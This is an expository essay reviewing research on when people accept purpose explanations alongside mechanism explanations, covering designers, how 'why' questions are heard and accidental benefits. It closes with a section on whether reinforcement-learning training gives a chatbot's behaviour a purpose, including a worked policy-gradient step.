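We can tell the two cases apart by asking what would have happened without the useful effect. A person who has considered the history should say that fawns would not have spots if spots had never hidden anything, but that trees would still produce oxygen if no animal had ever breathed it. That person should then keep the purpose explanation of the spots and give up the one about the oxygen.

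## What does a known designer change?

Someone who believes that God made trees so that animals could breathe has a reason to keep the purpose explanation of the oxygen. On this view, trees might well not produce oxygen if animals had never needed it. So a designer can make a purpose explanation acceptable when it otherwise wouldn't be. But people could mean three different things when they say that designers matter:

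- *A designer is required.* People accept a purpose explanation only if they think someone intended the feature to serve the purpose.
- *A designer makes a purpose explanation more satisfying.* People can accept one without a designer, but they accept it more readily, or like it better, when there is one.
- *A designer protects a purpose explanation.* When people learn the mechanism, they are less likely to drop the purpose if they know that someone intended it.

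The third claim matters most for compatibility, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### Is a designer required?

Nearly all the students who read that lemurs' large eyes evolved by natural selection accepted a purpose for the eyes, although nobody in the story wanted lemurs to have them. But some of these students may have had a creator in mind. Researchers can check this by asking about purposes and makers separately.

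In *Intuitions About Origins*, Kelemen and DiYanni (2005) asked 55 London schoolchildren, 31 aged about seven and 24 aged about ten, three sets of questions about the first ever thunderstorm, flood, river, mountain, bird, monkey, boat and hat. For the thunderstorm, the children first said in their own words why it occurred. Then they chose between a mechanism explanation (cold and warm air rubbed together in the clouds) and a purpose explanation (to give the earth water so everything would grow). Finally, they said whether "someone or something" had made it occur or it just happened. The question about a maker came last so that it could not prompt the children to give purpose explanations.

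Kelemen and DiYanni found a link between purposes and the belief that "someone" was responsible, the only answer they counted as a designer. They grouped "something" with "it just happened" because several children who said "something" had a physical cause in mind. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's summary, which links purposes to the belief that "someone or something" was responsible, is therefore broader than the finding.

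Children who more often said that someone had made the six natural things also gave more purpose explanations for them (a correlation of 0.30) and chose such explanations more often (0.31). Adjusting for age reduced the correlations to 0.27 and 0.24. A correlation of 0.3 means one score accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in the other.

The percentages are more useful for deciding whether a designer is required:

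| First ever... | Chose the purpose explanation | Said that someone made it |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorm and flood | 30% | 41% |
| River and mountain | 55% | 42% |
| Bird and monkey | 45% | 66% |
| Boat and hat | 86% | 87% |

For the river and the mountain, children chose the purpose explanation more often than they said that someone was responsible. So in at least 13 percent of cases, and at least 21 percent among the older children, a child chose the purpose without saying that someone was responsible. Children also gave purposes for these two things when answering in their own words, with an average of 1.11 purpose explanations for the pair, so they can't have chosen the purpose only because the mechanism sounded worse.

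The gap is reversed for storms and animals. In at least 11 percent of cases involving a thunderstorm or flood, a child said that someone had made it happen but chose the physical explanation. So believing in a maker doesn't guarantee that a child will prefer a purpose explanation either.

People who don't mention a designer may still have one in mind. In Kelemen and DiYanni's study, how often children mentioned a maker in their own words did not correlate with how often they gave purposes (−0.02) and had only a weak, non-significant correlation with how often they chose purpose explanations (0.13). Kelemen and DiYanni think the children left the maker out because "for carrying people" already implies one. Their data on boats and hats support this. Of the children who chose the purpose explanation, 90 percent said that someone had made the first hat and 83 percent said so of the boat, but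 only 18 percent mentioned both a maker and a purpose when explaining either object themselves.

### Can people believe in a maker without admitting it?

Adults who say that nobody designed nature might still think of it as designed when they have no time to reflect. *The divided mind of a disbeliever* (Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen, 2015) tested this with people who did not believe in God or any higher power. Participants saw 40 photographs of natural things, such as a giraffe, a mountain and a hurricane, mixed with 80 other pictures. For each natural thing, they judged, yes or no, whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Some had unlimited time to answer, and others had 865 milliseconds.

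The table gives the percentage of natural things for which participants said yes.

| Participants | No time limit | 865 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-religious North Americans | 22% | 38% |
| Members of North American atheist and secular groups | 3% | 16% |
| Non-religious Finns | 12% | 22% |

Other participants judged whether a *human* had made the things. Even in a hurry, they said yes to no more than 9 percent of the natural things, so time pressure did not simply make people say yes to everything. The increase in yes answers also occurred for nonliving things, so people were not just counting a giraffe's parents as its makers.

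These results are about belief in a maker, not acceptance of purposes. A person can believe that someone made a mountain without having any idea what it is for. But the results weaken the argument that non-religious people who accept purposes in nature can't be thinking of a designer.

They don't weaken it very much, though. Even in a hurry, the non-religious participants said that 62 to 84 percent of the natural things were not made by anyone. The task was also hard enough to cause mistakes in the other direction. Hurried members of atheist and secular groups wrongly said that 17 percent of the cartoon characters were not made by anyone, which is about how often they said that some being had made a natural thing.

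Järnefelt and colleagues also looked separately at non-religious people who rejected every statement suggesting that nature itself has powers or a soul. Under time pressure, these people in the atheist and secular groups said yes to 5 percent of the natural things, whether the question was about any being or about a human. This gives no sign of a hidden belief in a nonhuman maker. Similar people in Finland said yes to 17 percent when asked about any being and 6 percent when asked about a human. Both comparisons involve few people, because the researchers divided the 74 people from the atheist and secular groups, and the 47 from Finland, among four conditions.

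### Purposes as relationships within nature

*Teleological reasoning about nature* (ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, 2013) questions whether a statement such as "rainclouds are for giving animals water" has to be about design. It suggests that the statement may describe what clouds provide for an animal that needs water. On this account, the purpose depends on whose point of view the speaker takes, and one thing can have many purposes. A pine tree can be a nesting place for a bird and a source of shade for another animal without anyone having intended either use.

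They draw partly on research with Indigenous communities, where people often think about nature in terms of such relationships. Menominee children and adults, for example, may say that porcupines kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting light reach the ground. This accurately describes what happens in the forest, so it would be odd to treat it as confusing porcupines with artifacts.

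The London children's answers fit this account as well as they fit design. When they explained animals, rivers and mountains in their own words, 109 of their 119 purpose explanations were about something other than the thing's own benefit. Kelemen and DiYanni took this to suggest that children think of natural things as similar to artifacts, which also serve others. But ojalehto and colleagues would expect the same answers, because a relationship needs at least two parties.

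Other evidence does distinguish the two accounts. If purposes were only relationships, children's answers about purposes should not depend on whether they believe in a maker. The correlations of about 0.3 are weak evidence against this. Patients with Alzheimer's disease provide evidence for it. They accept unusually many unwarranted purpose explanations but, as ojalehto and colleagues point out, are no more likely than their healthy peers to mention a creator. If people had to believe in a designer to accept a purpose, the patients' belief in designers should have risen too.

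Some of these relational statements may not be purpose explanations. Joo and colleagues note that "trees are for providing oxygen" makes sense even if the speaker isn't trying to explain why there are trees. Someone who means only that animals use the oxygen makes no claim about causes, so learning about photosynthesis doesn't contradict what they meant. This reading fits the London study less well, because the question there was why the first river existed.

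A relationship can also be part of the cause. Birds that live in pine trees eat harmful insects and spread the trees' seeds, and ojalehto and colleagues describe places where pines have done badly after birds left. So it is partly true that pines grow in the California mountains because they are homes for birds. This meets both of Wright's conditions without a designer, because housing birds is an effect of the pines and also helps explain why they are there.

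They also criticize the mechanism explanations that researchers offer as alternatives. "Because they grow from tree seeds" explains almost nothing about why the earth has trees, so people may choose a purpose just to get a more informative answer. A better alternative would be that animals, birds and insects pollinate trees and spread their seeds. If people chose this explanation more often than the one about tree seeds, their earlier preference for purposes would be weaker evidence of what they believe.

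Purpose explanations don't seem to require a designer. People often accept purposes without mentioning or endorsing a designer, and natural selection gives them a good reason to do so. But believing in a designer probably leads some people to accept purposes they would otherwise reject.

### Is a purpose more satisfying with a designer?

In the stories about caves and similar objects, students accepted the purpose explanation more often when someone had intended the effect (86 percent, compared with 50), but selective breeding had no advantage over natural selection. According to the generality account, this is because a designer helps mainly by making the process familiar, and so adds little when natural selection is already a familiar process.

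If this is right, a designer should matter more for thunderstorms than for birds' beaks, because most people know of no other process by which the needs of plants could bring about a storm. The London study can't test this prediction, because Kelemen and DiYanni report only correlations that combine animals, objects and events. These correlations also don't establish that belief in a maker came first, since a child whose family says God sends rain to help plants grow learns the purpose and the maker together.

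A known designer's intention also doesn't always determine what people think an artifact is for. Joo and colleagues describe an earlier study by Siegel and Callanan in which participants learned about a new kind of object. Its maker had meant it for trapping bugs, but many people now used it to catch rain. Adults mostly answered that it was for catching rain, and so did children aged five and older. As with the drinking straws that became wind chimes, the new use changed what people thought the object was for, though it can't explain why the object has its shape.

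People may also find an explanation satisfying because it comforts them or gives them a sense of who they are. In *Scientific and Religious Explanations, Together and Apart*, Davoodi and Lombrozo describe a study in which adults judged scientific and religious answers to "How did the universe come to exist?" One scientific answer was the big bang, and one religious answer was that God had set creation in motion billions of years ago. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that an answer was true, then rated it on five statements about qualities such as logic and evidence and five about qualities such as comfort.

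The more strongly people believed an answer, the higher they rated it on both sets of statements. But people who believed the answers equally strongly rated the scientific ones higher on logic and evidence, and the religious ones higher on comfort and personal meaning. So a divine designer may make an explanation more satisfying without making it seem better supported. The answers also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a designer. For example, the religious answer about creation didn't include God's purpose in creating the universe.

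### The hard case of artifacts

If a known designer makes people less likely to doubt a purpose explanation, they should doubt the purposes of artifacts least. Everyone knows that someone made telephones for communication, so learning about the circuits should not make anyone doubt that purpose.

Heussen's *When functions and causes compete* (2010) suggests the opposite. According to Lombrozo and Gwynne, Heussen found that people discounted purpose explanations in favor of mechanism explanations, but only for artifacts. Their one-sentence summary omits the design and the numbers, so we don't know several things that could change what the result means: how large the effect was, whether participants read about a designer, whether they knew that the function had helped to produce the feature, and exactly what question they answered.

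The stranton, one of the artifacts Lombrozo and Gwynne invented, is a device with a translucent exterior. A compound called polycleristyrene makes it translucent, which allows the parts inside to run on solar power. The description does not mention a maker or say why anyone chose the compound. The maker may have wanted to let the light in, or may have chosen the compound because it was cheap and got the translucence by luck.

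In the second case, the compound and the purpose are alternative explanations for the translucent exterior. Learning about the compound should make us less confident that anyone wanted the translucence, just as learning about a tennis opponent's serve should make us less confident that Ellen had flu. The device has a designer in both cases, so the difference depends on whether the designer chose the mechanism in order to get the feature.

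In the story of Sally's caves, by contrast, "because Sally enlarged them" describes what she did to get louder echoes, so it could hardly make anyone doubt that she wanted louder echoes. If Heussen's mechanisms were more like the compound, the result would be consistent with the 86 percent who accepted both explanations of designed features in stories like Sally's.

It is still unclear why people would discount the purposes of artifacts but not those of organisms. One possibility is that hearing about a gene doesn't make people think of a rival reason for a useful feature. No one picks a gene because it is cheap, and people who know about natural selection may assume that genes for useful features spread because the features were useful. Another possibility is that participants started out more confident about what artifacts are for, so their confidence could drop more. Participants may also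 have taken the question to be about how a feature came to be there, in which case the mechanism would have been the better answer whatever they believed about the purpose.

These are all guesses, and the experiment may have a simpler explanation. But even the brief summary counts against the idea that having a designer is enough for people to accept a purpose explanation alongside a mechanism. It is more plausible that people accept both when they think the designer used the mechanism to achieve the purpose.

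The stranton could be used to test this. Participants would first rate how confident they were that the translucence was there to let in light, and then learn about the compound. Some would also learn that the maker chose the compound for its translucence, and others that the maker chose it for its price. Confidence should fall only in the second group. If it fell just as much in both, even knowing that the maker deliberately chose the mechanism would not keep people from losing confidence in the purpose.

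Results from the older London children also suggest that belief in a maker gives purpose explanations limited protection against mechanism explanations. When explaining in their own words, these children gave about as many purposes for the bird and monkey as the younger children did (an average of 1.00 for the pair, compared with 1.10). But when they had to choose between a purpose and a mechanism, they chose the purpose 35 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the younger children. Kelemen and DiYanni suggest that hearing the mechanism reminded the older children of science they only partly knew. Yet 58 percent of the older children's answers said that someone had made the first bird or monkey. Because the children had to pick one explanation, we can't tell whether they became less confident in the purpose or just thought the mechanism was a better answer.

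### God and science as rivals

Some research suggests that people treat God and science as competitors. Shtulman and Lombrozo's *Bundles of Contradiction* describes an experiment by Preston and Epley (2009) in which participants read a passage about the big bang that ended by either supporting the theory or casting doubt on it. Participants then sorted words into positive and negative as fast as they could. Before some of the words, "science" or "God" flashed on the screen for 15 milliseconds, too briefly to notice.

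People who had read that the theory was sound sorted positive words faster, relative to negative ones, after "science" than after "God". People who had read the doubts showed the reverse. In a similar test, people who had thought of God as able to explain a great deal had more positive associations with God relative to science.

This is evidence of some kind of opposition, but not clearly of discounting. The comparison is relative, so the pattern could arise if people came to like science more while their feelings about God didn't change. It also measures quick reactions to two words, and someone might react more warmly to "science" after reading about the big bang yet still believe just as firmly that God caused it.

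When people have time to consider particular explanations, they often accept both kinds. Shtulman and Lombrozo describe a study of adults in South Africa who understood well how AIDS spreads. Most accepted both biological causes, such as unprotected sex, and supernatural ones, such as witchcraft. Davoodi and Lombrozo report that Iranian adults, however religious they are, also see religious values as compatible with the value of science. But among religious adults in the United States and China, those who are more religious tend to value science less.

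But people can accept both explanations without seeing how they fit together. Shtulman and Lombrozo, reviewing work that includes a 2012 paper by Legare and colleagues, say that some people explicitly reconcile the two kinds of cause, for example by seeing germs as the immediate cause of an illness and witchcraft as the more distant one. Many others switch between the two, depending on the event or on whether they are in a hospital or a church.

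Davoodi and Lombrozo describe three ways of combining natural and supernatural explanations, which they take from Legare and Visala (2011):

- People can use each for a different thing. After death, the body decomposes and the soul goes to heaven. In *target-dependent* thinking of this kind, the explanations don't compete because they aren't about the same thing.
- People can list both without saying how they are connected. One person explained that we die because it is time to join our loved ones in heaven and because our organs wear out. This is *synthetic* thinking.
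- People can say how one works through the other. Another person explained natural disasters by a chain of events over millions of years, which God had started. This is *integrated* thinking.

These examples come from a study in which more than 350 US adults answered questions about life, death and the universe. More than 600 others then classified the answers as scientific, religious, both or neither, and chose "both" about 10 percent of the time. As with the one-sentence explanations of plants and garments, this figure is only a minimum for how many people accept both kinds of explanation.

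### Evolution as God's means

Only integrated thinking treats a mechanism as something the designer uses. The best-known example is the belief that God works through evolution. In a 2014 Gallup poll that Davoodi and Lombrozo cite, 31 percent of US adults agreed that humans developed over millions of years from less advanced forms of life, with God guiding the process. Some of the London children may have had a simple version of this idea. In at least 21 percent of cases involving the bird or the monkey, a child chose the physical explanation, which alluded to evolution, and also said that someone had made the first bird or monkey.

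Suppose a believer thinks that lemurs have large eyes because God wanted them to catch bugs at night. There are two ways this could have happened:

1. God gave lemurs large eyes directly.
2. God guided natural selection so that lemurs would come to have large eyes.

Whether natural selection threatens a believer's confidence that God gave lemurs large eyes for a purpose depends on how the believer thinks God acted. If the believer thinks God made the eyes directly, selection is a rival explanation. Learning that lemurs with larger eyes had more offspring suggests that God did not need to make the eyes, and perhaps did not. If the believer thinks God worked through natural processes, the same fact describes how God made the eyes. Selection then has the same role as Sally's enlarging of the caves, and gives the believer no reason to become less confident in the purpose.

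This protection has a weak point, because learning about natural selection doesn't support the belief that God guided it. A listener who wants only enough causes to explain the eyes may stop at selection and see no need for God. How people describe the mechanism may matter too. Davoodi and Lombrozo report an experiment by Rutjens and colleagues (2010) in which some people first thought about an unpleasant situation they could not control. These people were more likely than others to prefer intelligent design to evolution, but only when the account of evolution emphasized chaotic and unpredictable processes rather than order. The participants were fairly secular and the study was about the need for control, so it doesn't directly test belief in guided evolution. But an orderly process is probably easier to think of as someone's method than a chaotic one.

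A believer who stops thinking that God guided evolution can keep the purpose explanation of the lemurs' eyes, because large eyes became common by helping lemurs catch bugs. Rain has no such history of selection, in which wetter weather became common by being good for plants. If a believer decides that nobody planned the weather, the plants' need for water no longer helps explain why rain falls.

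## Which question do people hear in "why"?

"Why do trees have leaves?" can be a question about how leaves grow on a tree or about what leaves do for the tree. Someone who answers "they grow from buds" doesn't disagree with someone who answers "to catch sunlight", because they are answering different questions. So some apparent preferences for one explanation over another may be preferences about which question to answer.

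A small difference in wording can change how people answer. In *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, American participants answered a question beginning "How come...?", which suggests an interest in how something came to be. The researchers couldn't find a Japanese phrase with the same nuance, so they used "naze", which is closer to "why". Their prepared categories didn't clearly fit 35.4 percent of the Japanese explanations, compared with 15.7 percent of the American ones. The researchers think this is mostly because "why" also invites answers about how an ability works or what it is for.

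### Explanations as answers

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can ask different questions in different contexts, just as "Which one do you want?" is about apples if the speaker is carrying a basket of apples. On his theory, the context of a why-question settles three things:

- The *topic* is the fact that needs explaining, such as that kangaroos have long tails.
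- The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The question might be why kangaroos have long tails rather than short ones, or why they have long tails rather than long front paws.
- The *relevance relation* is the kind of answer the questioner wants, such as a mechanism or a purpose.

The kangaroo example comes from *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017), which also discusses one of van Fraassen's own examples. Suppose we ask why blood circulates through the body, rather than not circulating. "Because the heart pumps it through the arteries" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both reasonable answers. The topic and contrast class are the same for both, so the answers must differ in the relevance relation.

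If this is right, a purpose and a mechanism need not compete. "Because the heart pumps it" competes with "because the arteries squeeze it along", since both explain what moves the blood, but not with "to bring oxygen". Learning about the heart therefore gives us no reason to doubt the purpose. Mayr and Tinbergen reached a similar conclusion about biology. Van Fraassen's theory also suggests why people might overlook this. People can use "why" to ask either question, and someone who has settled on one may treat an answer to the other as a bad one.

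Wanting one answer more is also no reason to doubt the other. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen argues that caring more about one sort of question doesn't make a theory that answers it more likely to be true.

Philosophers disagree about how much context matters to explanation. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the view that the truth of an explanation depends on which relevance relation the context selects. But the prediction about compatibility doesn't depend on that view. Even if "to bring oxygen" explains circulation in every context, it is still compatible with the explanation that the heart pumps the blood.

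But answers to different questions can bear on each other. "How did the hats come to glow in the dark?" and "What is the glow for?" are different questions, yet learning that the hat maker picked up the wrong dye should make us doubt that the hats glow so that drivers can see joggers.

Van Fraassen's best-known example has the same feature. A guest at a country house asks why a tower has to cast such a long shadow over the terrace. His host says that the shadow's length follows from the tower's height, which he set at one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth, in her honor. A housemaid later says that he built the tower where he had killed a woman he loved. By her account, the tower had to be that high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love.

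In the housemaid's version, the shadow explains the tower's height, the kind of explanation Cummins thought absurd. But her version also gives the tower a different history, in which the owner intended the shadow, so the example is as much about history as about context.

### What adults hear

In *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, Joo, Yousif and Keil tested which question people hear in "why". They gave 100 US adults 12 "why" questions, four each about animals, artifacts and non-living natural things. Examples included why the mononykus (a dinosaur) has such a long tail, why a baking tool is full of holes and why some rocks are so pointy. For each question, participants chose what the person asking really wanted to know, such as how the tail became long or what its purpose is.

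Another 100 adults saw the same pairs of more specific questions without the "why" questions, and chose which question in each pair they would rather have answered.

| Kind of thing | Took "why" to be about purpose | Would rather learn the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 86% | 75% |
| Artifacts | 95% | 92% |
| Non-living natural things | 13% | 20% |

Because participants had to choose one question or the other, the last row means that 87 percent heard a "how" question about things like rocks, and 80 percent preferred to have that question answered.

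Adults who have to choose between explanations show the same pattern, mostly picking purposes for body parts and mechanisms for rocks. Joo and colleagues suggest that people may like a purpose explanation because it gives them the information they wanted, whether or not they think the purpose caused anything. For example, if you learn that an unfamiliar machine makes coffee, you know what to expect from it and how to use it, even though you still don't know how it came to have its parts.

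This is plausible, but the match between questions and explanations doesn't show which one influences the other. Adults mostly think rocks have no purpose, so they may assume nobody would ask what rocks are for. In that case, a belief about rocks would determine both the question they hear and the explanation they choose. Participants also couldn't say that the person wanted to know both things, so we can't tell how many heard both questions.

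Kelemen's experiment on prehistoric animals shows that people's choice of explanation doesn't depend only on which question they hear in "why". Adults chose purpose explanations of an animal's features far less often when the purpose was social than when it benefited the animal itself. The questions had the same form, so the difference probably came from how good the answers were.

### Guessing the question from the answer

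A third group of 100 adults did the task in reverse, as on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They read an answer, such as that the mononykus's long tail helps it balance while running, and wrote a question that might have led to it. They were told not to use the word "why".

Each person saw six purpose explanations and six mechanism explanations. The researchers scored a purpose question as 1, a "how" question as −1 and anything else as 0, then added up the scores for each kind of explanation, so each total could range from −6 to 6. The average was 1.42 for purpose explanations and −1.74 for mechanism explanations. So people connected each kind of explanation with its own kind of question, but the connection was much weaker than in the first experiment.

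The scoring may be partly responsible. It counted any question containing words such as "how" or "cause" as a "how" question. But a natural question for the answer about the tail is "How does the mononykus keep its balance?", which would have counted against the expected result.

The same sentence about the tail explains both what the tail is for and how the animal balances, so it gives the purpose of a part and a mechanism of the whole. This is close to Cummins's view that functions explain how a larger system does what it does. Whether a sentence is a purpose or a mechanism explanation can therefore depend on what the listener wanted explained.

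### When parents answer

Adults' real answers to children's questions look quite different. In *Why Things Happen*, Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues studied 48 families of Mexican descent in California, each with a child between three and five. For about two weeks, mothers reported what their children had asked and how they had answered. Of the 431 questions that called for an explanation, 87 percent could have been about either a cause or a purpose, such as "Why do trees have leaves?" The table shows how parents answered these ambiguous questions.

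| Subject of the question | Causal answer | Purpose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 68% | 20% |
| Artifacts | 57% | 18% |
| Non-living natural things | 55% | 31% |
| Social behavior | 59% | 26% |

The remaining answers explained nothing, such as "I don't know".

Parents gave a purpose only 18 percent of the time, which is surprising if adults nearly always hear "why" as a purpose question when it is about an artifact. The sample is small, with about 28 answers about artifacts and 49 about non-living things. But recordings of another boy, Abe, talking with his parents show a similar pattern. When he asked ambiguous questions about artifacts, 52 percent of the answers gave a cause and 21 percent gave a purpose.

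One likely reason for the difference is that children ask about different things. "Why is my daddy's car white?" is about an artifact, but the color probably has no purpose. "Why did the rocks fall?" is about a single event. All 12 of Joo and colleagues' questions seem to have been about features for which they could offer a purpose. Kelemen and colleagues also counted a wide range of answers as causal, including one mother's statement that she worked because she liked to.

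Parents may also hear a purpose question but answer with a cause. Kelemen and colleagues suggest that parents may think causes are harder for children to discover, and trust children to work out the purpose afterward. So an adult's answer doesn't reliably show which question they heard.

When children asked unambiguous questions, the answers mostly matched the type of question. All seven questions like "What is it for?" received purpose answers. Questions clearly about causes received causal answers 63 percent of the time and purpose answers 6 percent of the time.

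Parents rarely gave more than one answer. The 431 questions produced 454 answers, counting failures to respond, so at most 23 questions (about 5 percent) received two or more. In one case, the mother who liked her work also said that she worked to make money. As with Lombrozo and Gwynne's one-sentence task, we can infer little from this about whether people would reject the explanation they left out.

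### Purpose answers that don't explain

If people accept purpose answers because they want to know about purposes, they should accept some that give no cause. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022), in *Understanding “Why”*, tested this in experiments with 880 people in total. Participants endorsed purpose answers that addressed an implicit question about purpose, even when they were explicitly non-causal. The researchers concluded that someone can endorse a purpose answer to a "why" question without endorsing it as an explanation.

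This would make some cases of compatibility easy to understand. A listener who takes "to hide from predators" only as a report of what a fawn's spots do has no reason to think it conflicts with a genetic explanation. But that listener has accepted only one explanation, the genetic one, along with a fact about what the spots do.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, by contrast, argue that people take purpose explanations as claims about causes. Each view could be right about different listeners, or about the same listener on different occasions. "Why?" leaves listeners to decide which question they are answering, but they do separate the two readings when researchers spell out the question. In the experiment on straws that became wind chimes, Joo and colleagues told participants that someone wanted to know either what explains the tubes' features or what the tubes are for, and the new purpose did better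 as an answer to the second question.

### How it came about and how it works

"How" questions are ambiguous too. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021), in *What is a 'mechanism'?*, adopt a distinction from the philosophy of science between two types of mechanism explanation. An *etiological* mechanism is a series of past events that produced something, such as a river eroding rock to form the Grand Canyon. A *constitutive* mechanism is a set of parts whose interaction keeps something going, such as the motor and gear that make a clock tick.

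One hundred adults watched short animations, such as an owl twisting its neck almost all the way around. They preferred to learn how the twisting works (the constitutive question) rather than how the neck came to exist (the etiological question). Another 100 adults chose which of two explanations they found more informative. The constitutive explanation was that the owl's neck bones have large openings, in which veins and arteries can slide without breaking. The etiological explanation was that the openings grew larger as the bones grew, and the veins and arteries then grew through them. People preferred the constitutive question and explanation for animals, artifacts and non-living natural things.

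The animations probably exaggerated this preference. Each showed something in motion, so people would naturally wonder how the motion works. A photograph of the Grand Canyon might have made people more curious about its history.

Even so, the distinction could explain why some researchers find that people prefer mechanisms and others that they prefer purposes. According to Joo and colleagues, studies that find a preference for mechanisms tend to use constitutive mechanisms, such as a pump that pushes cooling liquid through a refrigerator's pipes, while studies that find a preference for purposes tend to use etiological mechanisms. Kelemen's mechanism explanation of the mononykus's tail, for example, was that its feathers were big and stuck out from behind its body.

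People's knowledge of the subject may also matter. In *Core knowledge influences explanatory reasoning in children and infants*, Berson and Feigenson (2025) had 26 preschoolers choose between purpose and mechanism explanations for natural and physical events. The children strongly preferred mechanisms, which the researchers attribute to children's early knowledge of how objects behave. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that young children always want to know the purpose.

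The sub-types should also affect compatibility, although these experiments did not test this. A constitutive mechanism usually leaves open why the thing exists. Learning how an alarm clock's circuit works, for example, gives no reason to doubt that the clock is for waking people up. An etiological mechanism explains where the thing came from, which can support the purpose explanation, as with the lemurs' large eyes, or undermine it, as with the accidentally glowing hats.

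Most of the mechanisms in the stories about caves, gophers and lemurs were etiological, so those results provide little evidence about how people combine a purpose with a constitutive mechanism, which is an account of working parts. People might also choose constitutive mechanisms over purposes because they like that kind of explanation better, without doubting the purposes.

### What the listener needs to know

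People may also judge an answer by what they plan to do with it. Vasilyeva and colleagues imagine two people studying kangaroos. Ana, who wants to diagnose the animals' ailments, may prefer a mechanism explanation of their tails, while Bob, who wants to understand their adaptations, may prefer a purpose explanation.

In their first experiment, 412 participants read about invented organisms and artifacts. Glentas, for example, are microorganisms with light-seeking receptors that make them rise to the ocean's surface during the day, which helps them replenish their oxygen. Participants rated explanations of features like this from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Some knew that they would next have to predict whether a new organism or object had the feature based on its causes, while others knew that they would have to do so based on its functions.

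The second experiment, with 496 people, gave participants the role of a museum assistant who had to find out either what produces a feature or what it is for. It also fixed the contrast class. One question, for example, was why a refrigerator gets colder when its food is close to spoiling, as opposed to not getting colder. The average ratings were as follows:

| Experiment | Participant's task | Mechanism explanation | Purpose explanation |
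|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict from causes | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| 1 | Predict from functions | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| 2 | Find out what produces a feature | 7.29 | 6.90 |
| 2 | Find out what a feature is for | 6.19 | 7.52 |

People in both experiments rated each kind of explanation higher when it suited their task. The differences were modest, about 0.6 to 1.1 points, and even the unsuitable explanations scored above 6. The second experiment excluded 317 people who failed a memory check, so its results come from the more attentive participants.

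A third experiment, with 246 people, gave a less clear result. Some participants first played a guessing game whose feedback indicated that either causes or functions were the better clue. Mechanism explanations averaged 7.97 among people who had learned that causes were useful and 6.78 among those who had learned that functions were. Purpose explanations barely differed between these groups (5.95 and 6.13), and both averages were below the 7.17 among people who had played no game. So learning that functions were useful did not clearly make purpose explanations more appealing.

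The first two experiments also gave weak evidence that the two kinds of explanation compete. People who rated mechanism explanations higher rated purpose explanations slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.19 in both experiments. The tasks themselves pushed the ratings in opposite directions, but this accounts for less than a fifth of the correlation if the groups were about the same size. The rest may reflect lasting differences in which kind of explanation people prefer. This isn't discounting in the usual sense, because nobody rated both explanations of the same feature.

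The high average ratings are better evidence about compatibility. Every description included both the mechanism and the function, and people still rated purpose explanations at about 7 out of 9. Knowing the mechanism clearly didn't make people reject purpose explanations, but we can't tell whether it lowered the ratings, because every participant knew it.

### Can the question account for compatibility?

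How people interpret a "why" question explains which explanation they choose more directly than it explains why they accept both. In the stories where someone had intended the effect, most students accepted both explanations. If they had taken "Why are Sally's caves large?" only as a question about purpose, they should have said that "Because Sally enlarged them" failed to address it. Either they heard both questions in "why", or they heard one and accepted an answer to the other.

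The account could explain why people seem to discount purposes when they don't. Suppose 90 percent of listeners at first take "Why do fawns have spots?" as a question about purpose, but only 60 percent do once someone has mentioned a gene. Suppose also that people who hear a purpose question rate "to hide from predators" 6 out of 7, while people who hear a "how" question rate it 2. The average rating would drop from 5.6 to 4.4, although nobody had become less sure that the spots are for hiding.

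These numbers are invented, but the shift is realistic. Lombrozo and Gwynne's participants gave fewer purpose explanations after reading examples of mechanism explanations, perhaps because the examples led them to hear "why" as a request for mechanisms. Something similar might have happened in Heussen's study, where people discounted the purposes of artifacts.

To find out, researchers would have to fix the question and then measure discounting, and no study seems to have done so. Vasilyeva and colleagues came closest, but they fixed only the contrast class and left open whether "why" was about a mechanism or a purpose. A better experiment would ask some people "What are the spots for?" and others "Why do fawns have spots?" Before and after learning about the gene, both groups would rate how likely it is that the spots are for hiding and how well this answers their question. If learning about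 the gene only changes which question people hear, the "why" group should rate hiding as a worse answer afterward, but neither group should think it less likely that the spots are for hiding. If people discount the purpose itself, even those asked what the spots are for should become less sure that they are for hiding.

Accidental benefits are a harder problem for the account. In four experiments, Joo, Yousif and Knobe found that people decide what an object is for partly by how people use it now, whether the community recognizes that use and how well the object serves it. An unplanned benefit can meet all three standards. So if people hear "why" only as "what is it for?", they should often accept an accidental benefit as the answer. But most of Lombrozo and Carey's students rejected the purpose explanation when the useful feature was an accident.

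Perhaps the accident changed the question the students heard, since there is little point in asking what the caves' size is for if Sally never meant to change it. But then they heard a different question because they knew the history, so the question can't replace the history as the explanation of their judgments. The causal wording of the answer about echoes may also have mattered, and students might have accepted a plain statement that visitors enjoy the echoes more readily.

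## Does training give behavior a purpose in the same sense?

A chatbot that apologizes when a user corrects it does so because of its training. Its programmers chose examples and rewards, and an automatic procedure adjusted the chatbot's internal numbers, called *weights*, until the chatbot behaved roughly as they wanted. They probably didn't write a rule about apologies. "It apologizes to keep the user happy" is a purpose explanation, and "it apologizes because training set its weights that way" is a mechanism explanation. On Wright's analysis, the purpose explanation is correct only if keeping users happy is part of why the chatbot apologizes, which depends on whether training is a consequence etiology.

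### One step of reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Consider a system with only two actions, A and B, and one adjustable number, called the *logit*, which sets the probability of choosing A:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The logit starts at 0, so p(A) = 0.5. The system happens to choose A, which earns a reward of 1. A standard rule then updates the logit:

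change = step size × reward × gradient of log p(A)

The gradient is the rate at which log p(A) rises as the logit rises. It equals 1 − p(A), which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 1, the change is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The logit is now 0.5, and p(A) is about 0.62.

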